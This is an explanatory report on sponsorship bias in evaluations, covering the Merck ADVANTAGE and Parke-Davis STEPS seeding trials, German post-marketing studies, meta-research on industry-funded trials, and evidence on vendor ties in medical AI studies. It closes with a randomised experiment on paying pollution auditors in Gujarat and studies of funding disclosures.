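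Edelman also denied that the marketing department ran the trial. He said that the medical and scientific affairs department of Merck's US division designed it and that the heads of clinical research, biostatistics and regulatory affairs approved it. In his view, the award nomination only praised marketing staff for using the research. That reading does not fit the nomination's wording well. The staff wrote that the trial was "designed and executed in the spirit of the Merck marketing principles", which describes how Merck planned the trial rather than how it used the results.

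Two other documents are more open to dispute. In one, an employee wrote that ADVANTAGE might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents". Edelman said the employee worked in public affairs and did not understand the term, which is possible. In the other, a 2001 e-mail, Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, complained about "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". Edelman said Scolnick was reacting to the cardiovascular results, not to the trial's research question. Scolnick did worry that such studies gave the FDA data that could compromise larger trials, which partly supports Edelman, but he also called the spending on them wasteful.

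Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a seeding trial. Edelman reserves the term for trials with a strictly commercial purpose and no scientific benefit, which would exclude almost any competent trial. Hill thinks the science behind ADVANTAGE was sound but calls it a seeding trial because marketing was its main purpose. Sox and Rennie suggest that doctors should perhaps worry less about motive and more about whether a trial's question is important and unanswered. By that test, a trial with a commercial motive can be worth joining, though they still want a consensus that it is wrong to deceive participants and ethics boards about a trial's purpose. The documents are good evidence that marketing was a leading purpose of ADVANTAGE and that Merck concealed this, but much weaker evidence that the trial had no scientific value.

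### The critics' own interests

Hill and his colleagues had a conflict of interest too. They found the documents while working as paid consultants to people suing Merck over Vioxx, and Merck called their article biased. Their search method could also have skewed the evidence. They searched a database of about a million documents for terms such as "seeding trial" and "marketing", read about 2,000 of the results and identified about 100 as relevant. This search would find documents in which staff discussed marketing, but could easily miss a memo that discussed only the scientific case for the trial, so the 100 documents cannot show how much of Merck's planning concerned marketing.

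The conflict does not change what Merck's employees wrote. Edelman disputed the documents' meaning but not their authenticity, and Merck was free to publish others that supported its account. The description of Lisse's role also came from Lisse himself rather than from the consultants. The quoted documents are therefore reliable evidence of what some Merck staff thought they were doing, but the claim that marketing came first depends more on which documents the researchers selected.

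### STEPS

The second case is STEPS, a trial of the epilepsy drug gabapentin (Neurontin) by Parke-Davis, which later became part of Pfizer. Krumholz, Egilman and Ross reconstructed the trial in 2011 from documents that emerged in litigation over illegal marketing of the drug. *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*, in Psychiatric News, reports that Parke-Davis recruited 772 investigators and 2,759 patients, fewer than four per investigator. The patients consented to a study of the safety and tolerability of different doses, on a form that did not mention marketing.

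STEPS was scientifically much weaker than ADVANTAGE. According to the medical news site MDedge, Parke-Davis deliberately recruited doctors with little or no experience of clinical trials and trained them poorly. There was no control group, and everyone knew which drug the patients were taking. The protocol's rigid schedule for raising the dose led to the exclusion of 87 per cent of the subjects. All the patients had seizures that other drugs had not fully controlled, so some would probably have had medical problems during the study even without gabapentin. Without a control group, nobody could tell how many of the problems the drug caused.

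Pfizer replied that gabapentin was FDA-approved, that doctors had prescribed it safely and effectively to millions of patients, and that researchers had studied it for more than two decades. Pfizer's reply defends the drug but does not explain why the trial needed 772 investigators. The critics again had ties to the other side. According to MDedge, Krumholz and Egilman were paid consultants to plaintiffs suing Pfizer over gabapentin, and Ross was an unpaid one. Egilman and Ross had also worked on the ADVANTAGE analysis, so the two cases come from overlapping teams using similar sources.

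### German post-marketing studies

Internal documents can reveal what staff intended and how they went about it, but not how common seeding trials are. Outsiders saw the Merck documents because patients sued over heart attacks, and the Parke-Davis documents because of a case about illegal marketing. A seeding trial for a harmless drug might never come to light. Sox and Rennie write that even the Merck files contained few details of how the marketing division had carried out the trial.

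Germany offers a wider view because companies there must notify the authorities of every post-marketing study, meaning a study of a drug or other medical product already on sale. By law, these studies are supposed to examine routine use and detect rare side effects. For *Contribution of industry funded post-marketing studies to drug safety* (2017), Spelsberg, Prugger and colleagues requested the notifications for 2008 to 2010. Transparency International Germany, an anti-corruption group to which several of the researchers belong, had to sue two of the three authorities that held the notifications. One of the lawsuits produced 6,925 pages on 558 studies by 148 sponsors.

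The studies had a median of 600 patients and 63 doctors, with a median of eight patients per doctor. That ratio is similar to the one in ADVANTAGE, though it does not prove a marketing purpose. The median payment to doctors was €200 per patient, and the median total per doctor per study was €2,000. A few payments were far higher, up to €2.08 million per doctor in one study. The companies planned to pay doctors more than €217 million over the three years. Only a third of the studies covered recently approved drugs, where unknown side effects are most likely to appear, but those studies paid doctors about twice as much on average as the others.

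Most of the studies were too small to find rare side effects. By the three-divided-by-*n* rule, a study needs about 30,000 patients to reliably detect a reaction that affects one person in 10,000. Only 21 of the 558 studies had a planned enrollment of more than 10,000 patients. A study of the median size could reliably detect only reactions that affect at least one patient in 200.

Many of the contracts also made the data and results confidential and the sole property of the sponsor. A contract from Merck Serono (a German company separate from the maker of Vioxx) bound doctors to secrecy for at least ten years after the agreement ended and gave the sponsor exclusive use of the results, including for advertising. Some contracts required doctors to report side effects only to the sponsor, not to the national reporting scheme. The sponsor still had a legal duty to pass serious reactions on to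 the authorities, but Spelsberg and colleagues could not check whether it did.

They could not trace any side-effect reports to the 558 studies, but the regulator's database does not record which study a report came from, so there may have been some. They found only five of the studies in scientific journals, although more than 90 per cent were due to finish by the end of 2013 and the search ran until 2015. Results may have appeared elsewhere.

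One study of the blood thinner dabigatran shows that evidence can arrive late even when a regulator has asked for it. The manufacturer planned to follow 300 patients with moderately impaired kidneys, a group in which doctors had reported severe bleeding. The study was due to end in February 2012, but a table of its results and side effects did not appear in a public trial register until June 2015. Meanwhile, Germany's drug commission had received 68 reports of severe reactions to dabigatran, but nobody could link them to a particular study.

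The notifications describe plans, so the actual numbers of patients and payments may have differed. They contain little evidence of motive, so Spelsberg and colleagues can show that studies with features of seeding trials were common in Germany, but not how many of them were seeding trials. The studies also predate changes to the European rules in 2012.

### What taking part does to doctors

Taking part in a study may change what doctors prescribe, whatever the company intends. Koch, Schleeff and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of physicians' participation in non-interventional post-marketing studies on their prescription habits*, compared 2,354 German doctors who had joined one of 24 post-marketing studies with 4,642 who had not. They matched the two groups on how much they prescribed in total and how much of the studied drug they prescribed the year before. The participants prescribed 8 per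 cent more of the drug than the others during the study and 7 per cent more in the following year.

German privacy law prevented the researchers from matching doctors by age or specialty, and some doctors may have joined because they already wanted to use the drug. Koch and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because companies tend to recruit doctors who are not yet enthusiastic about it.

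The researchers also scored each study for signs of a marketing purpose, such as unjustified payments, poor scientific quality and a secrecy clause. After they adjusted for the other signs, no single sign predicted how much more the participants prescribed. Twenty-four studies may be too few to reveal a modest relationship, but the result suggests a study can encourage adoption even if it shows few of these signs.

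### Signs of a seeding trial and how to check an AI pilot for them

Outsiders usually have to judge whether a study was run for marketing without seeing internal e-mails. *Clinical drug trials in general practice*, a review of Norwegian trial protocols, assesses a trial of the stomach drug esomeprazole this way, pointing to its use of about 400 family doctors with only a handful of patients each, its open design, and the launch of a costly new drug into a crowded market. Sox and Rennie list other clues, including the lack of a control group and a short study of a chronic disease, but warn that none is highly specific to marketing trials. ADVANTAGE had a control group and concealed which drug each patient was taking, so it would have passed some of these tests.

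The table applies five signs to AI pilots.

| Sign | Example from the drug studies | What to check in an AI pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Many sites with few users each | ADVANTAGE had about nine patients per site, and STEPS had fewer than four. | The number of cases at each site, and whether any site has enough to measure errors |
| No adequate comparison | STEPS had no control group, and ADVANTAGE used a high dose of the rival drug. | How staff perform without the tool under normal conditions |
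| Sites chosen for sales value | Merck sought out doctors who wrote most of the prescriptions. | Who picked the sites, for what reasons, and whether they were sales prospects |
| Marketing staff in charge | Merck's slide gave the marketing department the data analysis and the publications. | The job titles of the people who wrote the plan, analysed the data and drafted the report |
| Too small for its stated purpose | The median German study had 600 patients, far too few to find rare side effects. | The number of uses, compared with the failure rate that the vendor claims to rule out |

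A reader can check the first, second and last signs if the pilot report gives the numbers and describes the comparison. Checking the other two requires information that usually only the vendor and its customers have. A hospital that took part can ask who chose it and why, but a later buyer may have only the published account.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The commercial purpose of an AI pilot is often obvious. A hospital that tries a scheduling tool for three months knows that the vendor hopes to sell it, and may be running the pilot to decide whether to buy. The pilot does not deceive the hospital as Merck deceived its investigators. It becomes more like a seeding trial if the vendor presents it to staff or patients as safety research, or later offers it to other buyers as evidence of safety.

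Using many sites can also strengthen an AI study. A drug is chemically the same in every clinic, but an AI system's performance may depend on local scanners, record systems and staff. Testing it in many places, including some that had no part in building it, helps to show where it fails. Using many sites becomes a problem when each contributes very few cases. In the earlier X-ray example, if a hospital tested the tool on ten patients with the disease instead of 100, the standard deviation due to chance would rise from about 5 percentage points to about 15, and the hospital would learn very little about its own risk.

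Tracking use is also weaker evidence of a sales purpose in an AI pilot than in a drug trial. Merck did not need prescription counts to compare side effects, so its interest in them suggests a sales purpose. An AI vendor needs usage counts to calculate how often its tool makes errors. A pilot that reports how many staff adopted the tool and how many wanted to keep it, but never counts the tool's errors, would be a stronger sign of a sales purpose.

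The presence of the vendor's staff is also weaker evidence of a marketing purpose than it would be in a drug trial, because engineers may have to connect the system to a hospital's records and fix faults, and they may change the product during the pilot. It matters more whether the vendor's sales staff can choose which outcomes are measured or edit the report. The figures from Koch and colleagues don't apply to AI pilots either. A doctor can stop prescribing a drug one patient at a time, while a hospital may have to retrain its staff to stop using an AI system, so a pilot could have a larger or more lasting effect on adoption than a drug study does.

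## Meta-research on sponsored studies

Researchers check whether sponsored studies tend to turn out differently from others by collecting many studies, sorting them by who paid or took part, and comparing the results. This is a form of meta-research, or research about research. In medicine, researchers have repeatedly found sponsorship bias, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor's product more than other studies do. The cause is harder to identify, because companies also choose which products to test and what to test them against.

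### How the comparison works

The usual measure is a risk ratio, where "risk" just means frequency. If 76 of 100 sponsored trials favour the product being tested and 60 of 100 other trials do, the risk ratio is 76 divided by 60, or 1.27. Favourable results are then 1.27 times as frequent among the sponsored trials. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Researchers normally add a 95 per cent confidence interval (CI), a range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

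A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored trials were favourable 27 per cent more often than other trials, not that the product looked 27 per cent better in them. The ratio doesn't show what caused the difference. If bias caused all of it in this example, 16 of the 76 favourable sponsored trials, about one in five, would not have been favourable without sponsorship, but a reader could not tell which 16.

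### The Cochrane review

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

| What the researchers compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% CI | Papers |
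|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low, and the evidence on harms, which came from only four papers, as very low. They describe the results on harms as similar in sponsored and non-sponsored studies. But the confidence interval runs from about a third fewer favourable results in sponsored studies to nearly three times as many, so the review leaves open whether sponsorship affects what studies report about safety.

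Conclusions match results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, which is evidence that sponsored studies distort how they present their findings. If the conclusions matched the results in 90 of 100 independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean they matched in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. Readers can guard against this distortion by checking a study's conclusions against its data, if the study reports the data in full.

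Standard quality checks did not explain why sponsored studies were more favourable. Reviewers rate a trial's "risk of bias" by checking, among other things, whether it assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments, kept track of its patients and reported all its planned outcomes. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these points. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. But a trial can pass all these checks and still test a question that suits the sponsor. Merck's ADVANTAGE trial randomised and blinded its patients, and those checks would not have detected the high dose of the rival drug.

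### The most cited trials

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 highly cited trials. Industry paid for at least part of 409 of them, and 89 per cent of those 409 reached a conclusion that favoured the industry-sponsored treatment. Funding by industry alone was associated with favourable conclusions, with an odds ratio of 2.9.

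Siena and colleagues got the figure of 2.9 by comparing 303 trials funded only by industry with 106 that combined industry money with other sources. They could not have used trials without industry funding in the same way, because they were counting conclusions that favoured an industry-sponsored treatment. The figure therefore shows that conclusions were more favourable when industry was the only funder than when it shared the cost. It does not show how either group compares with trials that took no industry money.

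An odds ratio also makes a difference look larger than a risk ratio does when most results are favourable. Among the trials funded only by industry, 279 were favourable and 24 were not, so the odds were 11.6 to 1. With mixed funding the odds were 85 to 21, or about 4 to 1, which gives an odds ratio of 2.9. But the shares of favourable trials were 92 and 80 per cent, which gives a risk ratio of 1.15.

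Factors other than the funder's influence may explain some of this difference. COVID-19 trials were less likely than others to be funded by industry alone and less likely to favour the sponsor's treatment. The odds ratio of 2.9 does not adjust for this, and Siena and colleagues say that their results do not necessarily prove industry bias. They also found that full protocols were available for about 92 per cent of the trials funded only by industry, against 72 per cent of the rest. However, data were already available to others from only one of the 303 industry-only trials, against 15 of the other 297.

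### Better products, weaker rivals or missing trials

Sponsored trials could come out better for reasons that involve little or no distortion. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so a company has good reason to test only drugs that it expects to succeed. It may also run larger and better organised trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit. But the company might instead distort the evidence by comparing its drug with a weak rival, or with a strong one at an unsuitable dose, or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart by counting favourable results.

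*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) better isolates the effect of funding by comparing trials in which different funders tested the same drugs against each other. One example is Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, which researchers often compared with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Since the two drugs were the same in every trial, neither the quality of Effexor nor the choice of Prozac as the comparison can explain the difference.

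Oostrom repeated this comparison across 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug counted as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer had funded the trial or had ties to one of its authors. On average, drugs beat the placebo, or the least effective drug in the trial, by 0.35 standard deviations. A drug's advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when it was sponsored, or 49 per cent of that average. Sponsored drugs were also much more likely to rank as the most effective in their trial.

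Oostrom found that companies funded trials of more effective drugs and chose weaker comparison drugs. Both practices widen the gap in a simple count such as the Cochrane review's, but neither can explain a gap that remains when the drugs are the same. The gap was also wider (83 per cent of the average advantage) when Oostrom compared industry-funded trials only with one another. In those trials, each company benefits if its own drug wins, and two rival drugs cannot each be better than the other.

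Better trial design did not seem to explain the effect either. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in size, length, dose and most patient characteristics, and adjusting for the remaining differences reduced the effect only from 0.17 to 0.16. Measured design features explained an estimated 4 per cent of the effect, but the confidence interval extended to 45 per cent. Oostrom also could not measure everything that might matter, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

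Missing trials explained much more of the sponsorship effect. Sponsored trials were considerably more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, while for unsponsored drugs the link between results and publication was weak. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the effect by 20 per cent. But many more trials probably remain hidden. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 per cent had results in the data. If three hidden trials existed for every one that Oostrom could see, and they resembled the known unpublished ones, including them would remove about 90 per cent of the effect. This rough calculation relies on strong assumptions, but it is consistent with the finding that the effect became smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients.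 Other rules and norms on openness changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

Unpublished results also misled the buyer in the earlier example of the three secret pilots. However, Oostrom's evidence covers only psychiatric drugs, mostly antidepressants. Among the antipsychotic trials alone, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison and found a smaller and less certain effect. It combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. A meta-analysis pools trials that ask much the same question, so comparing trials within each one removes much of the effect of companies choosing better products or weaker rivals to test. The researchers divided the odds ratio from commercially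 funded trials by the one from other trials, so a figure below 1 meant commercial trials reported larger benefits. The overall figure was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with no difference.

The result depended on what the eight studies had measured. The figure was 1.06 (with an interval that included 1) for studies that looked only at whether funding was commercial, and 0.88 (interval 0.79 to 0.97) for those that looked at the risk that the funder had influenced the trial. At 0.88, if independent trials found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20 per cent, trials at high risk of influence would report a cut of about 30 per cent. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, but it compares different sets of studies, and they say the findings need confirmation. They are now building a larger database, COMFIT. A preliminary analysis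 of about a fifth of it, presented at the Peer Review Congress 2022, gave 0.90 for commercial funding (interval 0.84 to 0.96).

These studies suggest that part of the gap in the Cochrane review comes from which treatments companies choose to test and what they compare them with, but that some of it remains when the treatments are the same. They also suggest that a funder's control over a trial may matter more than the funding itself.

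### Fields with little or no gap

Sponsorship bias does not appear everywhere. *The Influence of Industry Affiliation on Randomized Controlled Trials of Platelet-Rich Plasma* (Ta, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 trials of a treatment for knee arthritis in which doctors inject the joint with concentrated blood platelets. Three of the six trials with industry ties (50 per cent) favoured the treatment, as did 16 of the 31 without them (52 per cent).

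However, six trials are too few to rule out a bias of the usual size. If the Cochrane ratio of 1.27 applied here, about 66 per cent of industry-linked trials would be favourable, but a sample of six would still contain three or fewer favourable trials about a third of the time by chance. Ta and colleagues may also have missed some industry ties. They searched an American database of payments to doctors, but 34 of the 37 trials took place outside the United States, and the database could not be used for trials without American authors.

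Ta and colleagues cite a 2013 review that found a contrasting result for the same disease. It covered trials of hyaluronic acid, which doctors also inject into arthritic knees. None of the trials with industry ties had a negative result, compared with 35 per cent of those without. Ta and colleagues suspect that randomised trials leave less room for industry influence than weaker designs do, but that would not explain the contrast, since both reviews covered randomised trials.

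The gap also varies between larger fields. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* compares the odds of a good outcome with the tested treatment to the odds with the control, in trials from 2013 to 2015. In cancer trials, the odds ratio was 1.89 with for-profit funding and 1.13 with non-profit funding. In trials of devices and procedures, it did not differ by funder. Lundh and colleagues, however, found that sponsorship was linked to favourable conclusions about as strongly for devices as for drugs, though only four papers allowed that comparison. Regulators generally treat medical AI as a device, so the figures for drugs may not apply to it.

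### Designers and developers who test their own products

Some evidence from outside drug research is closer to AI, because it concerns prediction tools and programmes whose results depend on how people use them. For decades, prisons and psychiatric hospitals have used structured tools to judge who is likely to become violent. Some of these tools work like simple algorithms, in which an assessor scores a person on a fixed list of factors and a table converts the total into a probability. The tools' designers can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, and gain professional recognition if the tools do well.

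Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, compared studies by the designers of nine violence risk assessment tools with studies by other researchers. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. If a tool wrongly flags 30 per cent of the people who do not go on to offend, a ratio of 6.22 implies that it catches about 73 per cent of those who do, while 3.08 implies about 57 per cent.

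This gap is large, but the evidence for it is not very strong. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. The difference was no longer clear when the researchers counted moderate-risk people as low risk instead of high risk, and was borderline after they adjusted for type of offence and participants' age and ethnicity. An earlier review by Harris, Rice and Quinsey had found similar accuracy in both kinds of study, but they had co-authored two of the tools they reviewed, and they reported no statistical tests.

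Singh and colleagues suggest several causes. Designers may be reluctant to publish studies in which their tool does badly. They may also train assessors more carefully and follow the manual more closely, or test the tool on people similar to those they built it for. Their results could then be accurate for ideal use but still mislead a prison with less training and a different population. The available measures of study quality, including whether assessors were trained, did not explain the gap, but many studies gave little detail.

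Twenty-five of the studies had a tool's designer or translator as an author, and none of the 25 published a statement disclosing that interest. At least six of the 16 journals involved asked authors to disclose conflicts. Singh and colleagues point out that some authors may have disclosed the interest to a journal that chose not to print it.

Education research provides a stronger test of whether developers simply have better products. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (2020), Wolf, Morrison and colleagues compared evaluations of the same programme, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs. They drew the evaluations from the What Works Clearinghouse, an American collection of reviewed education research, and adjusted for other differences between the studies. When the developer had conducted or paid for the evaluation, the average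 effect was 1.7 times as large as in independent evaluations. If independent researchers found that a reading programme raised scores by 3 points, a developer's study would typically report about 5.

Wolf and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but they found some evidence that developers are more likely to withhold disappointing results. Independent researchers must usually report to a government or foundation whatever the outcome, while a developer that commissions a study can choose not to release it. Developers may also have given schools more help during the studies they commissioned, which would have improved the results without any reporting bias.

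### How much evidence on medical AI is independent

Researchers have counted vendor ties in medical AI more often than they have measured the effect of those ties. The largest surveys concern radiology, where software helps doctors interpret scans. European rules require vendors to have clinical evidence for their products but do not require them to publish it, so journal articles are often the only evidence a hospital can see.

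van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 100 products sold in Europe and found none for 64 of them. For the other 36 they found 237 papers, of which 116, or 49 per cent, were independent of the vendor. They judged independence from each paper's authors, funding and disclosures, so they would have missed any tie that a paper did not reveal.

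Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in an update also titled *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, extended the survey to 173 products and to papers published by March 2023. The share of products with at least one peer-reviewed paper had risen from 36 to 66 per cent. Of the 421 newly added papers, 188 (45 per cent) were vendor-independent, and the other 55 per cent had a vendor tie. The independent share had been 49 per cent in the earlier survey, but the drop could easily be chance (*p* = 0.29), so the update does not show that independence is declining. Only about a quarter of the papers looked beyond technical performance and accuracy to effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs.

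Other reviews found quite different shares of independent research. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) classed 38 per cent of 131 studies of eye-imaging products as independent of the manufacturer. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classed 86 per cent of the literature it covered on stroke-detection software as independent. But for newer uses, the most favourable claims in that literature often came from manufacturers' technical briefs or industry-led pilot studies, while independent comparisons found that rival products performed about equally well. A hospital buying software for one of these newer uses may therefore find mostly vendor-linked evidence, even though most of the literature on stroke software is independent.

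These figures measure independence, not bias, and vendor ties don't seem to affect every aspect of reporting. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) covered 545 radiology studies, 269 of which had authors with a direct relationship to the manufacturer. Those studies were not significantly less likely than the others to report results separately for groups such as women or older patients.

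### Whether vendor-linked AI studies report better results

Researchers have to compare studies' results to detect bias. Two recent meta-analyses of medical AI do this in secondary analyses. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) covers software for detecting macular degeneration, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (2024) covers software for detecting broken bones. Both report sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the software correctly clears).

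| Software | Measure | Studies with vendor involvement or funding | Other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | Sensitivity | 93% | 89% |
| Macular degeneration | Specificity | 96% | 88% |
| Fractures | Sensitivity | 94% | 89% |
| Fractures | Specificity | 86% | 90% |

Eye studies with vendor involvement reported higher sensitivity and specificity than those without. The difference in specificity would matter in a screening programme, since it implies 4 false alarms instead of 12 for every 100 people without the disease. But neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 for specificity and 0.21 for sensitivity). The analysis also tested many other factors, such as camera type and clinic type, so one result this close to significance could well have arisen by chance.

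The fracture studies show no overall advantage with industry funding. The software missed fewer fractures in industry-funded studies but raised more false alarms. For 100 patients with a fracture and 100 without, this works out to 20 errors in the industry-funded studies and 21 in the others. A difference of this kind can arise if the software was set to flag images more readily in one group of studies. Only 4 of the 15 studies in this comparison had industry funding, and the two groups' confidence intervals overlap.

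The direct evidence on medical AI is therefore compatible with no bias, but also with a bias as large as those found for drugs and education programmes. Research on AI outside medicine has often examined other aspects of industry's role. For example, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry-funded papers attract more citations and increasingly cite one another. This may help vendor-linked findings spread, but it does not show whether those findings favour the funder.

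Even a clear difference in results would not necessarily mean that vendors had misreported anything. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses* (2026), a review of tools for diagnosing fungal infections, points out that when developers prepare the samples, run the instrument and interpret its output themselves, they are testing it with expert users. Errors that their skill prevented will appear when ordinary clinicians use the tool. A hospital should therefore expect worse results than the developer reported, even if the developer was honest, and it can measure the gap only by testing the tool with its own staff.

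A better test of vendor influence would follow Oostrom and compare the same AI product under different funders. This is harder with AI products than with drugs, because a drug's molecule stays the same while vendors keep updating their software. Only 27 per cent of the studies in the review of eye-imaging products stated which version of the model they tested. If an independent study gets a worse result than the vendor's, readers often cannot tell whether the two studies tested the same version.

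## Experiments on who pays the evaluator and on disclosure

Sponsored studies may report more favorable results than independent ones for reasons other than the money. Researchers can rule out most of those reasons by randomly assigning who pays the evaluator or which readers learn about the payment. Economists have randomized how pollution auditors in India are paid. Other researchers have randomized disclosure to doctors and students, with less consistent results.

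### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, each plant picks a certified audit firm and pays it directly. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes, and send their report to the plant and the state regulator. An auditor who reports a violation may lose the client to a more lenient firm.

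*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several rules that should have kept auditors honest. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

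The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed in the ordinary system. For the rest, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
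- Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, where auditors had no warning of re-checks. Auditors reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles and placed 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The re-checks found 59 per cent of the plants over the limit and only 19 per cent in that band. Readings just under the limit made a plant look compliant without attracting attention.

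Under the ordinary system, 56 per cent of the re-checked readings across all pollutants met the standard, but auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. Under the new system, that gap shrank to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued, as auditors in the new system put 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

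Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system than at plants in the ordinary system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close plants or cut off their power when they were slightly over the limit, but it took one of these steps more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit. The size of the average reduction depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the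 ordinary system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which of the four changes mattered

Each plant got either the whole package or none of it, so the experiment measures only the combined effect. The sample was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would achieve little alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would win business even with occasional re-checks. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing readings.

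Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, and this timing offers some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started, with no similar jump in the ordinary system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing, so they have to assume that nothing else changed for only one group of plants at the start of that year. They also found tentative evidence that re-checks improved accuracy, since audit firms in the ordinary system reported more accurately after a recent re-check of one of their clients.

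The trial is strong evidence that the package of reforms works, but it is weak evidence for any single part, so it does not prove that paying AI evaluators from a common fund would be enough on its own. The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, so they did not test whether plants would accept a levy. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but this relies mostly on uncertain figures for the harm done by pollution. Two years may also be too short to show whether the people doing the re-checks would eventually collude with auditors.

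### Whether readers discount sponsored evidence

Disclosure is easier than changing who pays. The sponsor still funds the study, but readers learn who funded it and decide how much to trust the results. Disclosure protects readers only if they adjust their judgement by roughly the right amount.

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012), 269 American specialists in internal medicine read summaries of three invented drug trials. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous the trials were and whether the summaries named a drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health, or no funder. The doctors could tell the rigorous trials from the weak ones, but regardless of rigor, they had less confidence in industry-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. Kesselheim said in Medical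 Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012) that the doctors marked down rigorous and weak industry trials to a similar degree. He worried that this would keep good industry research from reaching patients.

The doctors may have been right to discount even the rigorous trials. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that readers cannot see withheld data, unpublished trials or ghostwriting. If these problems are more common in industry research, some discount is rational, though nobody knows how large it should be. This fits the Cochrane review, in which standard quality checks did not explain why sponsored trials had more favorable results.

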